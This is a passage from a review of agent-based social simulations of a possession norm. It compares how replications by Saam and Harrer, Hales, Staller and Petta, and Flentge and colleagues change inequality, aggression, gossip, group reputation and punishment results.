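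In the version by Saam and Harrer, agents act one after another within a round. Several agents can no longer attack an eater at the same moment, and once one of them has taken the food, the others leave the victim alone. Saam and Harrer point out that an eater therefore loses less. But this cannot explain why their blind population is richer than the original one, because their blind agents fight more. They presumably do so because a thief's neighbours can rob it in turn before the round ends. At 8 units an attack, each of their blind agents loses about 784 more units to fighting than in the original and still finishes 561 units ahead, so they must eat more or walk less. Taking turns also stops agents from heading for the same cell at once. In the original, all but one of them lose a move when this happens.

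Hales loosened the timing further. His program picks an agent at random, lets it act, and repeats this 50 times a round, so about 36% of agents miss each round while others act more than once. In his outline of the program, a meal takes three actions (picking up the food, preparing it and eating it), although a note in the same paper gives two. If it takes three, the maximum average gain falls from 10,000 units to about 6,667, which would explain why his agents finish so much weaker than Saam and Harrer's.

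The extra caution of Hales's normative agents helps explain why they make so few attacks. It also means that they differ from his strategic agents only in following the norm, so their 8% advantage is what the norm adds when agents already choose their fights sensibly.

### When the norm stops equalising

In 1995 Conte and Castelfranchi concluded that the norm reduces inequality as well as aggression. Saam and Harrer suspected that this holds only in fairly equal societies. They traced this argument to Karl Marx, who held that norms follow the interests of the ruling class.

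They tested it by adding inheritance. Once every 100 rounds, each agent gets a chance to pair up with a neighbour. The two pool their strength and die, leaving two children in their places. In one experiment, the children share the inheritance equally, and in another, one child gets 90% of it.

In separate experiments without inheritance, food that appears on a stronger agent's cell can be worth more. An item on the cell of an agent with strength s is worth 20 + β(s − 40) units, with a minimum of 20, so strong agents gain more when β is larger. Agents eat large items in portions of 20 units, each taking two rounds.

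The next table gives the standard deviation of strength and, in brackets, that figure as a share of the population's average strength. The shares are calculated from the published figures.

| Condition | Blind | Strategic | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inheritance, equal food | 1,690 (35%) | 1,967 (33%) | 404 (5%) |
| Equal inheritance | 202 (4%) | 244 (4%) | 77 (1%) |
| Inheritance split 90 to 10 | 7,662 (158%) | 9,304 (156%) | 11,392 (154%) |
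| Food favours the strong, β = 0.2 | 4,832 (90%) | 6,070 (78%) | 2,275 (27%) |
| Food favours the strong, β = 10 | 7,651 (115%) | 8,453 (96%) | 7,879 (87%) |

With the 90 to 10 split, the standard deviation of strength is largest in the normative population and smallest in the blind one. Saam and Harrer conclude that the norm increases inequality in such a society. But average strength is also 53% higher in their normative population than in the blind one, which by itself raises the standard deviation. Relative to average strength, inequality is nearly the same in all three populations. Unequal inheritance, repeated up to 20 times in a match, overwhelms the norm's equalising effect but does not reverse it.

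When food strongly favours the strong, the normative population again has a slightly larger standard deviation of strength than the blind one, but the smallest relative to average strength. Saam and Harrer also ran a version in which agents could eat items of any size in one meal. Strength then rose into the hundreds of thousands, and they advised caution about the result. The normative population again had the largest standard deviation, but it was 39% of average strength, compared with 78% for blind agents.

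### Obeying only when well fed

Staller and Petta instead changed how the agents decide. In their version, an agent will attack an owner only if its hunger, defined as 8,000 minus its strength, is at least as great as its concern for the norm. If that concern is 6,000, for example, the agent ignores the norm until its strength passes 2,000, which takes the average agent about half the match. Partial obedience here means that agents start to obey once they are strong enough.

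| Concern for the norm | Average strength | Inequality | Attacks per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never obey) | 4,020 | 1,722 | 9,308 |
| 4,000 | 4,290 | 1,571 | 8,431 |
| 5,000 | 4,624 | 1,531 | 6,902 |
| 6,000 | 5,018 | 1,467 | 5,070 |
| 7,000 | 5,408 | 1,413 | 3,289 |
| 8,000 (always obey) | 5,955 | 418 | 1,482 |

Strength rises and attacks fall gradually as agents obey earlier. Inequality hardly changes until the last step, when it falls from 1,413 to 418. Staller and Petta explain that the norm protects strong and weak agents alike, so it preserves the differences that build up before agents start to obey.

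They also found that inequality kept growing almost as fast after the average agent had begun to obey, so early differences probably don't fully explain it. Agents below the threshold may get stuck there. They are weaker than every agent that obeys, so each time they attack one, they are defeated and lose another 4 units. The experiment included no values between 7,000 and 8,000, so the fall in inequality may be less abrupt than it appears in the table.

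### Gossip in Hales's rebuild

The cost of compliance also appears in Hales's rebuilt simulation. When he split the population evenly between normative and blind agents, the normative agents reached 3,037 units and the blind agents 5,051. In an even split with strategic agents, the normative agents reached 2,800 and the strategic agents 5,384.

Gossip narrows the gap between norm followers and strategic agents, or cheaters, from 2,584 units of strength to 437. The norm followers finish at 3,880 and the cheaters at 4,317. The remaining gap is about 10% of the cheaters' strength, twice the share in the original. Hales suspected that acting in random order weakens the effect of reputation, but he did not investigate how.

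Hales's figures support the claim that gossip redistributes the costs of compliance. The population's average strength stays between 4,092 and 4,100 units whether norm followers have no memory, image alone, or image and gossip. In the original, image alone made the population richer, but it does not here. Part of the reason may be that his norm followers already avoid attacking stronger eaters, so there are no hopeless attacks for memory to prevent.

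The larger gap changes what each half of the population would gain by switching strategy. The table uses Hales's figures to show the average strength of 25 agents following the strategy listed on the left.

| Strategy of this half | Other half strategic | Other half respectful, with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 4,134 | 4,317 |
| Respectful, with gossip | 3,880 | 4,451 |

In the original, norm followers with gossip did as well against strategic opponents as strategic agents did. In Hales's version, they did 254 units worse. When the other half of the population obeyed the norm, obeying it was still better, by 134 units. Each half therefore does best by copying the other. Gossip can sustain the norm under these conditions, but neither half of a population of cheaters has a reason to adopt it alone, even though everyone would be better off if both halves did.

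### Judging whole groups

Hales then let norm followers attach reputations to groups instead of individuals. He divided the 50 agents into equal groups, with each agent's membership visible to the others. A single attack on an owner permanently gives the attacker's whole group a bad reputation with the victim.

| What norm followers judge | Norm followers, no gossip | Cheaters, no gossip | Norm followers, gossip | Cheaters, gossip |
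|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2,870 | 5,329 | 3,880 | 4,317 |
| Ten random groups | 3,116 | 4,926 | 3,820 | 4,286 |
| Ten uniform groups | 3,416 | 4,767 | 4,370 | 3,906 |
| Two uniform groups | 3,960 | 4,281 | 4,559 | 3,730 |
| Two groups, one member of each swapped | 3,683 | 4,374 | 3,993 | 4,146 |

Norm followers win only if they gossip and every group consists entirely of norm followers or entirely of cheaters. With two uniform groups, a single robbery exposes all 25 cheaters, so the norm followers don't have to wait for each one to rob someone. The norm followers then finish stronger than they would if everyone obeyed (4,559 units against 4,451), because they can rob the cheaters freely while respecting one another.

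If one member of each group is swapped, the cheaters do better than the norm followers again. The cheater now among the norm followers soon robs someone, which gives its whole group a bad reputation. Norm followers then start to treat one another as cheaters, until nearly everyone acts strategically. Inequality among the norm followers rises from 713 to 1,791, close to the level in an all-strategic population.

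The damage can spread between groups too. If a member of the red group robs a norm follower from the blue group, the victim attacks an innocent red agent. That agent concludes that blue agents are cheaters and passes this on.

In further runs with ten uniform groups, norm followers did even better when they outnumbered the cheaters, but lost when they were in the minority. Hales speculates that human groups that stereotype others might prosper for a time, and that a few nonconformists could then bring down those groups' shared norms. He stresses that he did not try to check the model against any real society.

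### Punishment and power

Saam and Harrer had objected to the cheaters in the 1998 simulation, so they built a version in which the norm applies to everyone. An in-group obeys the norm and an out-group does not, and each agent has an equal chance of being in either group. They took the idea from the sociologist Hans Haferkamp, who argued that the powerful decide which behaviour counts as deviant.

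When an in-group agent sees an out-group agent attack someone next to it, it punishes the attacker. The punisher loses 4 units and the attacker loses 6, and the punisher's power rises by 1. Food that appears on an agent's cell is worth 20 units plus the agent's power. Each in-group agent also contributes 1 unit a round to a fund that the program divides equally among all 50 agents.

Against blind agents, norm followers now do better, with 3,717 units to 3,437. Against strategic agents, they reach only 2,086 units to 6,195, a wider gap than in the original. Punishing makes the norm followers' food more valuable, and the strategic agents steal it.

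The fund also accounts for roughly 2,000 units of the 4,109-unit gap between norm followers and strategic agents. Over 2,000 rounds, each norm follower loses about 1,000 units to the fund, after getting its own share back, and each out-group agent gains about 1,000.

Saam and Harrer introduced punishment, the fund and richer food together, so the results do not separate the effects of the three changes. They also acknowledge that the in-group's power keeps growing because nothing uses it up, which is a serious flaw. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that punishment makes compliance advantageous, even against blind agents.

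### Whether a possession norm can spread

In all these versions, the researchers decide at the outset which agents follow the norm. Neumann objects that the 1995 model does not explain how the norm passes from one agent to another or how an agent comes to adopt it. He finds the opposite weakness in Axelrod's model, which explains how norms spread but not what they do for society.

Flentge, Polani and Uthmann (2001), in *Modelling the Emergence of Possession Norms using Memes*, studied how a similar norm spreads in a different simulated world. Their agents live on a grid, where they gather sugar that grows back, reproduce, and starve if they run out of sugar. An agent with the possession norm marks cells as its own and takes no sugar from cells that others have marked. Agents get the norm from their parents or by imitating neighbours, and can lose it in the same way.

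In simulations by Flentge and colleagues, populations survived far more often in harsh conditions when every agent had the norm, because sugar had time to grow back on the marked cells. But when only half of the agents started with the norm and nobody punished violations, it established itself in only two of 2,500 runs (100 for each of 25 combinations of settings). Agents that ignored the marks ate better in the short term and had more offspring, so the norm died out. In harsh conditions, the population usually died out afterwards.

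Punishment could save the norm as long as punishers lost no sugar by punishing. It worked best when agents could see far, because more of them witnessed each violation. When punishing took 4 units of sugar from the punisher and 12 from the offender, agents that obeyed but left the punishing to others did better than those that punished. Punishment became rarer, and violating the norm became profitable again.

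These agents gain nothing directly by punishing, unlike the respectful agents of 1998, which get a meal when they rob a weaker cheater. Rational retaliation might therefore avoid the problem that Flentge and colleagues found, but they did not test this.

Saam and Harrer let agents in the food-gathering model learn norms from one another, and almost every run ended with one of the two groups extinct. They attribute this to the random placement of food. In some other models, a minority survives by clustering, but agents that must wander to find food cannot stay in a cluster.

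### Agents without a choice

Neumann calls the 1995 agents "normative automata" because the norm is built into them as a constraint. Saam and Harrer concede that their own agents have the same limitation. Staller and Petta's agents come closer to answering this criticism, since the same agent can break the norm when hungry and keep it later, but a fixed formula still determines which it does.

Neumann nevertheless considers the 1995 model an advance on older sociology. Sociologists had often explained norms by what society needs, as if society were an organism. Conte and Castelfranchi showed how a norm can benefit a population through individuals' actions alone. Their argument holds even if the agents do not understand the norm.

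The lack of human evidence is a more serious problem for applying the results to people. Squazzoni objects that Conte and Paolucci's 2002 book supports its theory of reputation by comparing simulations with one another, which can show that the theory is coherent but not that people behave as it assumes. He suggests experiments with people, or with people and artificial agents together.

Squazzoni also questions the assumption that obeying norms is good for society. In the model, it is always the cheaters who do harm, but in real life people can be loyal to a group that does wrong. His example is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, where the person who defied the group helped society.
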